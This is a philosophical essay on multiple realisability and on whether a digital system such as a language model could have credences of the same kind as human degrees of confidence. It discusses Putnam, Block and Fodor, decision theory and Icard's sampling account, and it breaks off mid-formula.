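# Multiple realisability and whether artificial systems can have the same kind of credence as humans

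## Credence, mental kinds and what it is to realise a state

Multiple realisability is the thesis that one kind of mental state can have different physical bases in different creatures or machines. Hilary Putnam introduced it in the 1960s for states such as pain and hunger, and it remains a standard position in the philosophy of mind. It can also be applied to credences, the degrees of confidence that people have in claims. If credences are multiply realisable, a digital system might have them in the same sense as a person does. This leaves separate questions about whether a digital system could have such a state, whether it would be the same kind of state as a human credence, and whether any existing system has one. Even if a digital system could have credences, the systems now in use may not.

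Suppose someone asks a film enthusiast how confident she is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and she says 75%. Someone else types the same question into a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, and it also outputs "75%". The model's half of this example comes from *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, by the Google researchers Keeling and Street (2024). They observe that scientists who evaluate language models often describe such results as facts about how confident the model is, and argue that the scientists generally mean this literally. Read literally, these descriptions imply that the woman and the model are in the same kind of state. This could be false because the model has no inner state that corresponds to the number, or because it has one that resembles a credence in some respects but is of a different kind,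 which Keeling and Street call a "schmedence".

The model produces its "75%" one token at a time. A program first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a numerical ID. The network converts each ID into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens that appear in similar contexts, and a stack of processing blocks then adjusts each list in the light of the other tokens. From the last block's results, the network computes a score x for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula, pₖ = exp(xₖ) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ), turns these scores into output probabilities that sum to 1. With only three candidate tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks one token at random, weighted by the output probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again on the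 longer text. This is how a model produces "David" and then "Fincher" when asked who directed the film. It produces "75" in the same way, and the probability of that token might have been 0.3, with 0.2 for "80". The 75% in the answer and the output probability behind it are therefore different numbers, and whether either of them measures a credence is a separate question.

### Credence and belief

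A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Philosophers usually model it as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A proposition is what a sentence states, so an English sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition.

Belief in the everyday sense is coarser than credence. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, describes it as a three-way attitude in which one believes a proposition, disbelieves it or withholds belief. Two people may both believe that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, one with a credence of 0.8 and the other with 0.99, and the difference will show when they decide whether to look it up before printing a quiz.

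Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related. On one view, belief is credence above some threshold. Lotteries are a problem for this view. With 10,000 tickets and one winner, the credence that a given ticket will lose should be 0.9999, yet plenty of ticket holders would hesitate to say they believe their ticket will lose. In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson instead treat credences as a kind of belief, with the degree fixed by what the person believes, so a credence of 0.75 in something is roughly the belief that it is 75% likely. Jackson's thesis defends a third position, that belief and credence are independent and neither reduces to the other.

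The dispute over whether belief and credence are independent attitudes matters for machines. Evidence that a system keeps track of which statements are true would be some evidence of belief, or something like it. If the two attitudes are independent, this is not yet evidence of credence, because a system could sort statements into true and false without having degrees of confidence in them.

### An inner state or a summary of choices

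In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) give the example of Franz, who walks from his office to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. Decision theorists represent such beliefs with a credence function P, which assigns a probability to each state s the world might be in, and such desires with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each outcome. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, Σ P(s) × u(outcome of the act in s).

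Mentalists take P and u to describe real states of Franz that help to cause his walk. Dietrich and List, who defend this view, compare such states to electrons, which nobody observes directly but few people doubt. Behaviourists take P and u only to redescribe the pattern of Franz's choices. They can appeal to a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, a theorist can represent that person as maximising expected utility relative to exactly one credence function. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers tea to milk and milk to water also prefers tea to water. The theorem yields numerical credences without reference to anything inside the person. Okasha (2015) says in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically adopt the mentalist reading and economists the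 behaviourist one. He thinks mentalism is better for describing how people behave, but that work on how they ought to choose needs the behaviourist reading.

The same-kind claim, that a digital system's credences would be the same kind of mental state as human ones, needs mentalism. If a credence of 0.75 only summarises a system's choices, two systems with nothing in common inside could have the same credence simply because the same number summarises their choices. There would be no inner state for neurons or chips to realise, so the thesis of multiple realisability would not apply. Keeling and Street add that the scientists' own practice fits only the mentalist reading. The scientists offer reported confidence, or the frequency of an answer over repeated trials, as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would want consistent choices. They also hope that confidence figures will give insight into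 the model's processing, which a mere summary of its choices could not do. This is good evidence of what the scientists mean, but no evidence that they are right.

Mentalists can still use behaviour as evidence. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists dig up pots and pans but theorise about how people lived. Similarly, a person's choices or a model's outputs may be evidence for a credence without constituting it.

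### Kinds, realisers and roles

"The same state" is ambiguous. The word "pepper" has six letters if we count every letter on the page, and three if we count only the different ones, p, e and r. Philosophers say it contains six tokens of three types. (These are not tokens in the language-model sense.) The woman's state of confidence and whatever is going on in the machine are two tokens, and the claim at issue is that they are of the same type.

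Some types are more useful than others because we can generalise from their members. What a chemist learns from a glass of water holds for a lake, whereas a person who examines one thing bought on a Tuesday learns nothing about the next. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, suggests thinking of kinds as the things we mention in our best explanations. On this approach, a mental kind is a class of mental states grouped together because they support common explanations and generalisations. Psychologists can explain why an unsure person hedges, checks a source, or changes her mind when a friend contradicts her. A machine's state is a good candidate for credence if those explanations also apply to it, and a schmedence if only the vocabulary carries over.

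All water is H₂O, so one kind goes with one physical make-up. Memory seems different. Polger notes that humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus and bees in virtue of mushroom bodies, and he allows that silicon chips might one day support memory too. A physical state realises a mental state, and is called its realiser, when a given system is in the mental state by being in the physical state. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007) uses a standard example from car engines. A valve-lifter is anything that lifts the valves in an engine of a certain design. In some engines a camshaft does this, and in others a different part could. Where a camshaft lifts the valves, it is the valve-lifter and not the cause of a separate object that is.

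Something is a valve-lifter because of the job it does, and the general term for such a job is "functional role". A mental state's functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, other states and behaviour. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Schwitzgebel borrows the example of poison to introduce the idea. A poison is whatever tends to sicken or kill those who swallow it, so arsenic and hemlock both qualify despite their different chemistry.

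Mental roles are harder to write down, because mental states act on one another. Block shows how to do it with a deliberately silly theory of pain, on which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The trick is to put a variable in place of each mental word:

A system is in pain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes loud noises and x₂, x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and the system is in x₁.

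The right-hand side has no mental words left and does not mention nerves. For credence, the list of causes and effects would have to be much longer and include evidence, desires and other credences.

A functionalist about credence can be a mentalist rather than a behaviourist, as long as the role includes links between inner states as well as inputs and outputs. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues against Dietrich and List that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioural approaches, and that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. This is partly right, since x₁ and x₂ in Block's formula have no features apart from their places in a network, and the ends of that network are inputs and outputs. But the formula also requires two states, one of which causes the other. A machine in which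 pin pricks triggered the noises and the wrinkling by two separate wires would behave identically but would not satisfy the formula. Block also recalls Putnam's perfect actors, who feel pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who feel none.

### Functionalism and computationalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the kind of state it is. Computationalism is the view that the functional roles that matter for the mind are computational. Philosophers have often conflated the two. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traces this habit to the influence of Putnam and Jerry Fodor in the 1960s, and holds that neither view entails the other.

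To see why, one needs an account of what computing is. Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, starts from digits, which he defines as physical states that fall into a finite number of clearly distinguishable types. A computing mechanism takes strings of digits and produces further strings from them by a general rule, and the result depends on the order of the digits. A pocket calculator does this. A stomach is also a functional system, with inputs, outputs and parts with particular roles, but it does not compute. Bites of food do not come in a fixed set of types, and digestion is not precisely sensitive to the order in which they arrive.

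Functionalism and computationalism don't entail each other. If functionalism is true, mental states are states with the right roles, but those roles might be more like a stomach's than a calculator's, in which case computationalism is false. If the brain computes and its computations explain how people behave, functionalism could still be false, because what makes a state the mental state it is might be, for example, the material of the brain or how the state feels. Piccinini (2009) points out in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* that computationalism follows from functionalism if all functional states are computational, and that functionalism follows from computationalism if the nature of mental states is entirely computational. He finds neither of these extra premises especially plausible.

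The distinction matters for the philosopher Paul Churchland's argument that functionalism is false because the brain is a network of simple units and does not work like a classical, step-by-step computer. Piccinini replies that this is a fallacy, because the argument counts at most against one version of computationalism. He also insists that computationalism is an empirical hypothesis that has to be tested by studying brains, and that intuitions about imaginary cases cannot settle it.

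Functionalism alone allows that something other than neurons could realise credence, but it does not establish that a digital computer could. Schwitzgebel points out that a functionalist may require concrete effects, as a computer model of an oven cannot cook a turkey. Similarly, someone might deny that a state is a credence unless it tends to move something in the world. Computationalism would help to show that a digital computer could realise credence, but the argument also needs the premise that the relevant computation is digital. Piccinini notes that if functionalism and computationalism are both true, multiple realisability follows, in the sense in which one program can run on different hardware.

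Keeling and Street rely on both functionalism and computationalism. If humans realise credences in neurons and language models realise them in a digital medium, then credences must be multiply realisable. They think accepting both views is the simplest way to secure this, though they do not claim it is the only way. Someone can also accept both views about credences without accepting them about the whole mind. Fodor's later theory applied computationalism only to propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief and desire that are directed at propositions. A critic who holds that pain requires more than a functional role may well be right, but that alone is not an objection to digital credences.

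## Putnam's argument that one mental state can have many physical bases

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed the identity theory, which holds that mental states are brain states in the same sense that water is H₂O. Its stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. The theory identifies each type of mental state with one type of physical state, so every creature in pain is in the same type of physical state, and the pain is that state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, early identity theorists expected scientists to find correlations between mental and physical states and then to identify the two, because this is simpler than supposing that two different things always occur together. If the theory holds for credences, a credence of 0.75 is a type of brain state, so a computer cannot have one.

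The best-known attack on the identity theory is Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States*, which first appeared in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates". Putnam begins by defending the theory against the charge that it makes no sense. Some philosophers had argued that pain cannot be a brain state because a person can know she is in pain without knowing anything about her brain. Putnam replies that, by the same reasoning, heat could not be the motion of molecules, since a person can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. His own objection is that the theory is probably false as a matter of fact. He proposes instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, a view he later argued against, as Shagrir (2005) recounts in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*.

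### Machine tables

Putnam takes his model from the theory of computing. A Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's model of a computer, is in one of a finite number of states at every step, and a table of instructions, called the machine table, determines what it does next. A probabilistic automaton is similar, except that its machine table gives only the probabilities of the next state and of the outputs. Putnam's version also has sensory inputs and motor outputs instead of the tape on which a Turing machine prints.

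For example, a worn coin-operated turnstile has two states, S₁ and S₂, and two inputs, a coin and a push on the arm. Each cell of the table gives the probability of what happens next.

| | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| **S₁** | 0.9: keep the coin and go to S₂; 0.1: keep the coin and stay in S₁ | 1: hold the arm and stay in S₁ |
| **S₂** | 1: return the coin and stay in S₂ | 1: let the arm turn and go to S₁ |

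One device that satisfies this table is purely mechanical. A bolt sits in a notch and blocks the arm. A coin falls onto a lever and lifts the bolt, though one coin in ten slips past. The raised bolt sends any further coins to the return tray, and drops back into the notch once someone pushes through. Another device has the same coin slot and arm but is electronic inside. A memory cell on a chip holds a low or a high voltage. A coin sets the voltage to high by crossing a light beam, but a random number generator makes the chip ignore one coin in ten. While the voltage is high, a magnet leaves the arm free and a flap diverts further coins. A turn of the arm resets the cell to low.

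S₁ is a bolt in a notch in one turnstile and a low voltage in the other. The table leaves out these physical details and identifies S₁ only as the state that usually changes to S₂ when a coin is inserted and stays the same when the turnstile is pushed, much as Block's formula for pain identifies x₁ by its causes and effects.

In Putnam's terms, a Description of a system is a true statement that the system has states connected as a given table specifies. The table is the system's functional organisation relative to that Description, and the state the system is in at a given time is its Total State. Functional organisation is relative to a Description because one object has many Descriptions. For example, someone who counts nothing as a change of state can describe either turnstile as a machine with a single state that it never leaves. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are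 Not*, credit this example to Putnam and point out that such a description fits everything. Having some Description is therefore not evidence that a system has a mind.

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, had already applied machine tables to people. If a human being is a probabilistic automaton, he wrote, then a robot with the same machine table has the same psychology, meaning that the same psychological laws hold for both. Robots with different physical make-ups could also share one psychology. But he did not infer that such a robot would have sensations. He put "sensation" in quotation marks when applying it to machines, and he judged that the usual arguments against the robot's being conscious were bad and that there were hardly any arguments in favour. The 1967 paper goes further and proposes that being in pain is being in a certain functional state.

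### What a creature needs in order to feel pain

Putnam spells out this hypothesis in four conditions:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, meaning that it has a suitable functional organisation.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, certain sensory inputs are the painful ones: an organism that fits the Description is in pain exactly when it receives at least one of them.

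Putnam admits that condition 1 is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. Condition 3 is meant to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. The account therefore depends mostly on what "of a certain kind" means, which he defines only roughly. The organism should have pain sensors, which normally signal damage to the body or dangerous temperatures and pressures, and something like a "preference function", or at least a partial ordering of preferences, that ranks their signals very low. It should also have something like an "inductive logic", by which he means that it can learn from experience.

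Putnam's account requires any creature that can feel pain to have something like belief and something like desire, but these resemble credence and utility only loosely. A partial ordering of preferences may rank water above mud without ranking water against shade, which is too little information to calculate an expected utility. An inductive logic like the one Rudolf Carnap was developing at the time assigns each hypothesis a degree of support between 0 and 1, which is much closer to a credence. But the ability to learn from experience is a weaker requirement than having such a logic. A sea slug that withdraws its gill more strongly after a few shocks has learned something, but we need not attribute a degree of confidence to it.

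Putnam comes closer to discussing credence when he describes how pain affects behaviour. What an organism does depends on its other values and beliefs as well as on its inputs, and it will put up with pain if that is the only way to reach a goal it values more. A thirsty dog, for example, may cross hot sand to get to water. A decision theorist would add that the dog's choice should also depend on its credence that the water is there. Putnam's sketch leaves room for such a state but does not describe it.

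In *The mental life of some machines* (1975), first delivered in 1962, Putnam asks what preferring, believing and feeling amount to in a machine, hoping to learn what they amount to in people. Piccinini reports that Putnam thought machines had beliefs and preferences in a sense that differed from the human one in many ways, and that he considered the differences irrelevant to his argument. Putnam also declined to discuss how far calling a machine's state a "preference" changes or extends the meaning of the word. He could reasonably leave that question aside, because his aim was to show that materialism, dualism and behaviourism are wrong even about machines. But anyone defending the same-kind claim has to address it, because if "credence" applies to a machine only in an extended sense, then what the machine has may be a schmedence.

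The numbers in a machine table are probabilities of what the machine will do, not credences. The turnstile's table gives a 0.9 chance that a coin will unlock it, but the turnstile has no degree of confidence in anything. An automaton whose table contained only 0s and 1s could still have a state that worked as a credence of 0.5. A language model's output probabilities seem to be like the turnstile's 0.9, because they determine how likely the program is to pick each token.

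### Why a credence is not a row in the table

Block and Fodor take the functionalists of the time to hold that each mental state corresponds to one row of a creature's machine table, and they argue against this view. Putnam's four conditions do not quite commit him to it, since they tie pain to a set of inputs, but several of Block and Fodor's arguments still matter for credence.

An automaton is in only one table state at a time, but a person can be in pain and think about lunch at the same time. A table is also a finite list, but there seems to be no end to what a person could believe, such as that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on, if we ignore the limits of memory and lifespan. The list also leaves out how beliefs are connected. The belief that it is raining is somehow part of the belief that it is raining and cold. We need that connection to say that a person should not be more confident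 that it is raining and cold than that it is raining.

Their most damaging argument is that identifying mental states with table states divides mental states too finely. Suppose that one person who stubs a toe will most probably say "damn" and another "darn". The two people's table states have different outputs, so their pains would be of different types. A table state is also defined partly by the states it leads to, so a difference in one state makes every state that leads to it different too. If every state can eventually lead to every other, two automata that differ anywhere have no states in common. Applied to credence, this would mean that two people with slightly different habits of speech could never be equally confident of anything, let alone a person and a machine.

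Block and Fodor conclude that mental states are more like what they call computational states, meaning any states one can characterise in terms of inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just typed a certain symbol. For example, a machine might track three unrelated propositions, including that it will rain, with eleven levels of confidence from 0 to 1 for each. It would need 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 table states to cover the combinations, and 121 of these would share the feature of a 0.7 credence in rain. Two such machines could then share that credence while differing in their other credences, which is how we ordinarily think of two people who agree about the weather. Functionalists still have to say which shared features count, and Block and Fodor think only the laws of psychology can settle that.

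### The octopus argument

Putnam argues against the identity theory from the variety of animals that feel pain:

1. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, there is one such state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses feel pain, and there may be creatures on other planets that do too.
3. It is very unlikely that a single physical-chemical state fits all of these creatures.
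4. So pain is very unlikely to be a physical-chemical state of the brain.

He then broadens the attack. Identity theorists hold that every psychological state is a brain state, so one exception is enough to refute them:

5. If the identity theory is true, any psychological state that a mammal shares with an octopus has the same physical-chemical correlate in both.
6. It is overwhelmingly probable that they share some state, such as hunger, that has different correlates in the two.
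7. So the identity theory is very probably false.

The words "unlikely" and "probable" are essential to Putnam's argument, because he is opposing one empirical hypothesis with another that he finds more plausible. He admits that the detailed work of confirming his own would be utopian, and he allows that biologists' findings could prove him wrong. He notes that the eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost identical structures although they evolved from different kinds of cells. Evolution might likewise produce the same physical correlate of pain in different species, even on other planets. Putnam cannot ignore this possibility, because his argument does not rest on the meaning of the word "pain". He replies only that the hypothesis is ambitious, and all the more so because identity theorists need it to hold for every psychological state.

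Putnam's case for functional states rests on the fact that we recognise hunger and thirst from behaviour. We would not call an animal thirsty if it did not seek out drink and stop once it had drunk enough. If two animals behave alike, that is some reason to think that their functional organisation is alike, but a much weaker reason to think that their chemistry is. He also expects psychologists to find laws that hold across species sooner than neuroscientists will.

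Putnam treats behaviour only as evidence of a mental state. Suppose a surgeon cuts all the motor nerves of two animals and also cuts the pain fibres of one. Neither animal can do anything, so they behave the same way, but only the one with intact pain fibres can feel pain. Putnam therefore sides with the mentalists in the dispute about inner states, as the claim that artificial systems can have the same kind of credence as humans requires.

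The argument's weak point is its assumption that "hungry" refers to the same mental state in a mammal and an octopus. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim later replied that human hunger and octopus hunger may be different mental states, each identical to its own physical state. Putnam's behavioural evidence does not rule this out, since two different states could produce similar behaviour.

Putnam's conclusion also does not establish that credence can have many physical bases. In the standard form given by John Bickle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the argument shows that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. Hunger in octopuses would establish this even if only a human brain could realise credence. To extend the conclusion to credence, one would have to show that octopuses have credences, which is much harder than showing that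 they get hungry, or give a reason to think that credence is a functional state.

### Evidence from brains, evolution and machines

Block and Fodor offer three kinds of support for the claim that creatures in different physical states can be in the same mental state. One is the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley's doctrine of equipotentiality, that many different brain structures can serve the same psychological function. They concede that it is disputable how generally this holds, but point to right-handed people who, after an early injury, process language in the right hemisphere instead of the left. This example has the advantage of coming from real human brains, but both hemispheres are made of the same sort of tissue. Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases involve different realisers in the relevant sense, and they have the same disagreement about ferrets whose visual nerves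 surgeons have rerouted to the hearing areas of the brain.

Block and Fodor also appeal to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. Similar bodies can have very different physiology, and they suggest that similar minds can too. Putnam had used the octopus eye to make the opposite point, that evolution might produce the same physical structure more than once. Both are possible, because natural selection favours whatever does the job. Whether the mechanisms also end up alike depends on how many mechanisms can do it. If only one arrangement of matter could track evidence and guide choices, every creature with credences would have that arrangement. We cannot tell from convergence alone whether there is one such arrangement or several. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar objection by the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro,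 who holds that convergent evolution is just as likely if mental states are not multiply realisable.

Finally, Block and Fodor appeal to machines. They argue that if psychological terms could apply to artefacts at all, then for any correlation between a mental state and a bodily state in some organism, engineers could probably build a psychologically similar machine that was physically different enough to break the correlation. This argument comes closest to the case of digital credences but supports it least, because it assumes that a machine could have psychological states. It can therefore be used against an identity theorist who grants that assumption, but not to persuade someone who doubts it. The entry in the Internet Encyclopedia calls the appeal to artificial intelligence little more than a promissory note, because researchers had not produced anything with psychological capacities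 like ours. Systems have become far more capable since then, but using them as examples would first require showing that their states are mental states of the kind we have.

### Fodor's extension to other sciences

In 1974 Jerry Fodor generalised the argument to the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, which each cover only part of what physics covers. Bickle explains that Fodor accepted what he called token physicalism, the view that every event studied by any science is a physical event. Fodor rejected the further claim that every kind in a special science corresponds to a kind in physics.

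Economics gives an easy illustration. Every payment is a physical event, but people pay with coins, cheques and taps of a phone, and a physicist would see no reason to group these together. A law that links paying to something else, such as owning what one has paid for, would disappear from view if we described only the metal, the ink and the radio signals. To reduce psychology to physics in the way Fodor had in mind, scientists would need "bridge laws" that connect the terms of the two sciences. If a mental kind M has many realisers, the law for it would have to look like this:

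x is in M if and only if x is in P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or … or Pₙ.

Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that the long list on the right would not be a kind in any physical science or appear in any real law. Even if accurate, the list might be useless for explaining anything.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used an example to show what a purely physiological account of behaviour would miss. Someone in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. She will almost certainly dial 1 again, because she believes there has been an accident, knows the emergency number and wants to get help. People can learn the number and find out about a crash in countless ways, each with its own neural details, and such an account would treat each one separately. Similar generalisations hold for degrees of confidence. The surer she is that someone is hurt, the more likely she is to call,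 however her brain produces that confidence. Fodor's argument allows for a kind that includes both her states and a digital system's, but whether any machine's states belong to that kind depends on whether generalisations like this one hold for the machine too.

### Possible cases and actual cases

A mental kind is multiply realisable if it could have realisers of different physical kinds, and multiply realised if it actually has them. A merely possible case is enough to refute the identity theory. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same thing as having a mass of 2.2 pounds (ignoring the rounding), nothing could have one without the other. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, there could be no pain without C-fibres. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Madeleine, whose pains occur with the firing of "q-fibres" instead. If someone like Madeleine is possible,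 then pain is not the firing of C-fibres, even if no such person exists.

The difficulty is knowing what is possible, because being able to imagine something, such as the robots in pain common in science fiction, is poor evidence that it could happen. The same entry gives the example of a solid sphere of uranium weighing more than 1,000 kilograms, which people could once have imagined even though the laws of physics rule it out. Likewise, someone may find it easy to imagine a computer with credences only because they don't know enough about credences.

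Actual cases avoid this problem, because whatever happens is possible. Whether there are any also affects how scientists should work. If every creature that has memories stores them by the same mechanism, psychologists have good reason to consult neuroscientists about that mechanism, even if others are possible in principle. But a lack of actual cases does not show that a kind cannot be multiply realised. All the creatures with credences so far might have had brains made of neurons, just as all aircraft once had propellers.

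The argument for digital credences has to show that a digital system could have credences, which multiple realisability alone does not establish. A kind is multiply realisable if it could have two different realisers, and both might be made of living cells. If humans and octopuses turned out to have credences with quite different neural bases, credence would be multiply realised, but a sceptic could still deny that a chip could realise it. An argument that includes chips has to start from what a credence does and show that a digital system could do it too.

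## What a state must do to count as a credence

To argue that a chip could do what a credence does, one must first say what a credence does. Philosophers have offered several accounts, which differ in how much they require of a system's internal workings. Almost any machine would qualify if making the right bets were enough, but requiring thoughts about probability might exclude dogs.

### Two systems that arrive at 0.8

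Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two jars. In the left jar 80% of the balls are red, and in the right jar 20%. She draws a ball from the chosen jar without revealing which jar it is, and the ball is red. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from the left jar. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

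P(left | red) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

System A does this calculation and stores 0.8 in its memory. System B instead estimates the number by simulating the game. In each run it picks a jar at random and draws a ball, and it keeps the run only if the ball is red. Once it has kept 100 runs, which takes about 200 attempts, it counts how many of them used the left jar. The proportion has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so B's estimate usually falls between 0.72 and 0.88.

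Each system can now buy a bet for 70 that returns 100 if the ball came from the left jar. A expects a profit of 0.8 × 100 − 70 = 10, so it buys. B follows a rule from Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*. It adds up what each act would yield across the samples, takes the act with the highest total and breaks ties at random. If 83 of the 100 samples used the left jar, buying would yield 83 × 30 − 17 × 70 = 1,300 and refusing would yield nothing, so B buys. It refuses if the count is below 70, and half the time if the count is exactly 70, so it refuses in about 0.9% of runs.

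### Bets and preferences

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey described a degree of belief as a causal property of the belief, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Bruno de Finetti made this more precise by identifying a person's credence with her betting quotient, the price she considers fair for a bet, divided by the amount it returns if she wins. Someone who thinks 80 is a fair price for a bet that returns 100 has a credence of 0.8. De Finetti could then explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. If a man will pay 75 for a bet on rain and 75 for a bet on no rain, each returning 100, a bookmaker can sell him both and make 50 whether or not it rains.

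By this standard A has a credence of 0.8 and B has one close to it, and what they are made of makes no difference. But betting quotients and credences can differ. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's credence in a claim may differ from her credence that the claim would be true if she bet on it. For example, someone may be 95% sure that she will not gamble this week. She would be foolish to pay anything for a bet on that, because buying the bet would make her lose it.

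Savage's theorem starts from preferences among acts of every kind, not just bets. As Keeling and Street set it out, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state the world might be in. The axioms include transitivity and the sure-thing principle, by which a person choosing between two acts should ignore any states in which both have the same outcome. For anyone who satisfies all the axioms, the theorem yields a single credence function and her utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

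This result, called a representation theorem, does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms. Many people judge a room more likely to contain a stove and a sink than to contain a stove, and Icard notes that no probability function fits such a ranking. B's preferences are also not fully stable, since it occasionally refuses a bet that it usually buys.

The uniqueness result also assumes that the person maximises expected utility. Suppose a theorist squares all of A's credences, so that Q(s) = P(s)², and says that A maximises Σ √Q(s) × u(outcome of the act in s). This predicts the same choices, but A's number for the left jar is now 0.64 instead of 0.8. There are good reasons to prefer 0.8, such as simplicity and the fact that Q breaks the laws of probability, but these reasons don't come from A's preferences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda has raised this sort of problem for the view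 that the theorem reveals a person's real degrees of belief.

The theorem also does not show that P corresponds to anything inside the person. Icard makes this point about the visual system, which neuroscientists often describe as estimating probabilities. Even if we could assign it preferences among gambles, the resulting numbers might not be the ones that explain how it works.

Stefánsson (2016) argues that comparative beliefs, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, are psychologically real and primitive, and that numerical degrees of belief are not. If so, a digital system with credences like ours would have to share our pattern of comparisons, and the numbers would only summarise it. Having "0.8" written in its memory would not give A such a credence unless the rest of the system treated the left jar as more likely than the right.

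In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis broadens the evidence from choices to the whole agent. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. The interpreter looks for the credences and utilities that best make sense of Karl's behaviour, and should also, where possible, credit him with beliefs that are reasonable given his evidence. An interpreter of B could therefore treat its rare refusals as noise and still assign it a credence of 0.8.

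Lewis's constraints do not mention neurons, so they leave the physical basis open. They are harder to satisfy than de Finetti's, though. A and B do nothing except bet on jars, and many different assignments of beliefs and desires would make sense of so little behaviour. An interpreter would have much more evidence about a system that also asked questions, made plans and changed them when it learned something new.

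Betting and preference accounts also leave the physical basis of credence open, but they can support the claim that humans and artificial systems can have the same kind of credence only if we read them as describing mental states. Their founders, Ramsey and de Finetti, may not have been behaviourists. Ramsey's phrase "causal property" suggests a real state of the person, and Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, doubts that either meant to deny that credences are mental states.

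### Responding to evidence and guiding action

Icard sees a common core in the various uses of "credence". A credence captures how plausible something looks to the agent, responds to evidence, and combines with the agent's desires to guide choice. Icard thinks psychology needs no further analysis of the concept. If scientists find a state that does all this and can be properly modelled with probability theory, they have found one sort of credence.

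These conditions are easy to satisfy if we apply them to a single occasion. Suppose engineers wire System C to buy the bet whenever the ball is red. C has an inner state that responds to evidence and guides action, and when the price is 70, C buys, as A does. But if the price rises to 90, A refuses while C still pays. If the two jars contain the same mixture, a red ball is no evidence of which jar it came from, so the probability is 0.5 and A refuses to pay 70, but C still buys. A credence has to make the right difference over a range of evidence and stakes, including cases that never arise.

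On this reading, Icard's conditions describe a functional role. They require a real inner state, as the same-kind claim does, but do not specify what it is made of. If they are correct, this makes them the most useful starting point for an argument about digital credences.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek hold that credence is conceptually separable from choice. They think we should treat it as a primitive concept, which we don't define in other terms but keep because it is useful in explanations. Their view has some plausibility, since a man who had stopped caring how anything turned out might still think rain more likely than snow. A defender of Icard's conditions can reply that the man's credence would guide his choices if he started to care again, just as a disconnected battery's voltage would drive a current if the battery were connected.

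Taking credence as primitive leaves its physical basis open. A concept that we cannot define may still refer to a particular kind of brain state, and Lennertz notes that philosophers who refuse to reduce credences to other mental states can still allow that they reduce to physical ones. Primitivism is therefore compatible with both the identity theory and digital credences. Icard objects that primitivism also leaves us without an account of what the numbers mean. We can tell that someone is more confident of the sunset than of having sausages for dinner without knowing why either state should have a number.

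### Credence as a disposition to sample

Icard's own proposal gives the numbers a meaning by identifying credences with propensities of a model in the mind. It also answers an old objection, pressed by Gilbert Harman, that the mind could not store all the probabilities it would need. If a room may or may not contain each of five objects, such as a chair or a lamp, there are 32 possible rooms and 80 questions of the form "how likely is this object, given that those others are present?" With 40 objects, there are over a trillion possible rooms.

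A small network can handle the five objects without storing the answers. It has one node for each object, and each node is either on or off. A positive weight connects objects that tend to occur together, such as stoves and sinks, and a negative weight connects objects that do not, such as stoves and chairs. The network repeatedly picks a node i at random and switches it on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−netᵢ))

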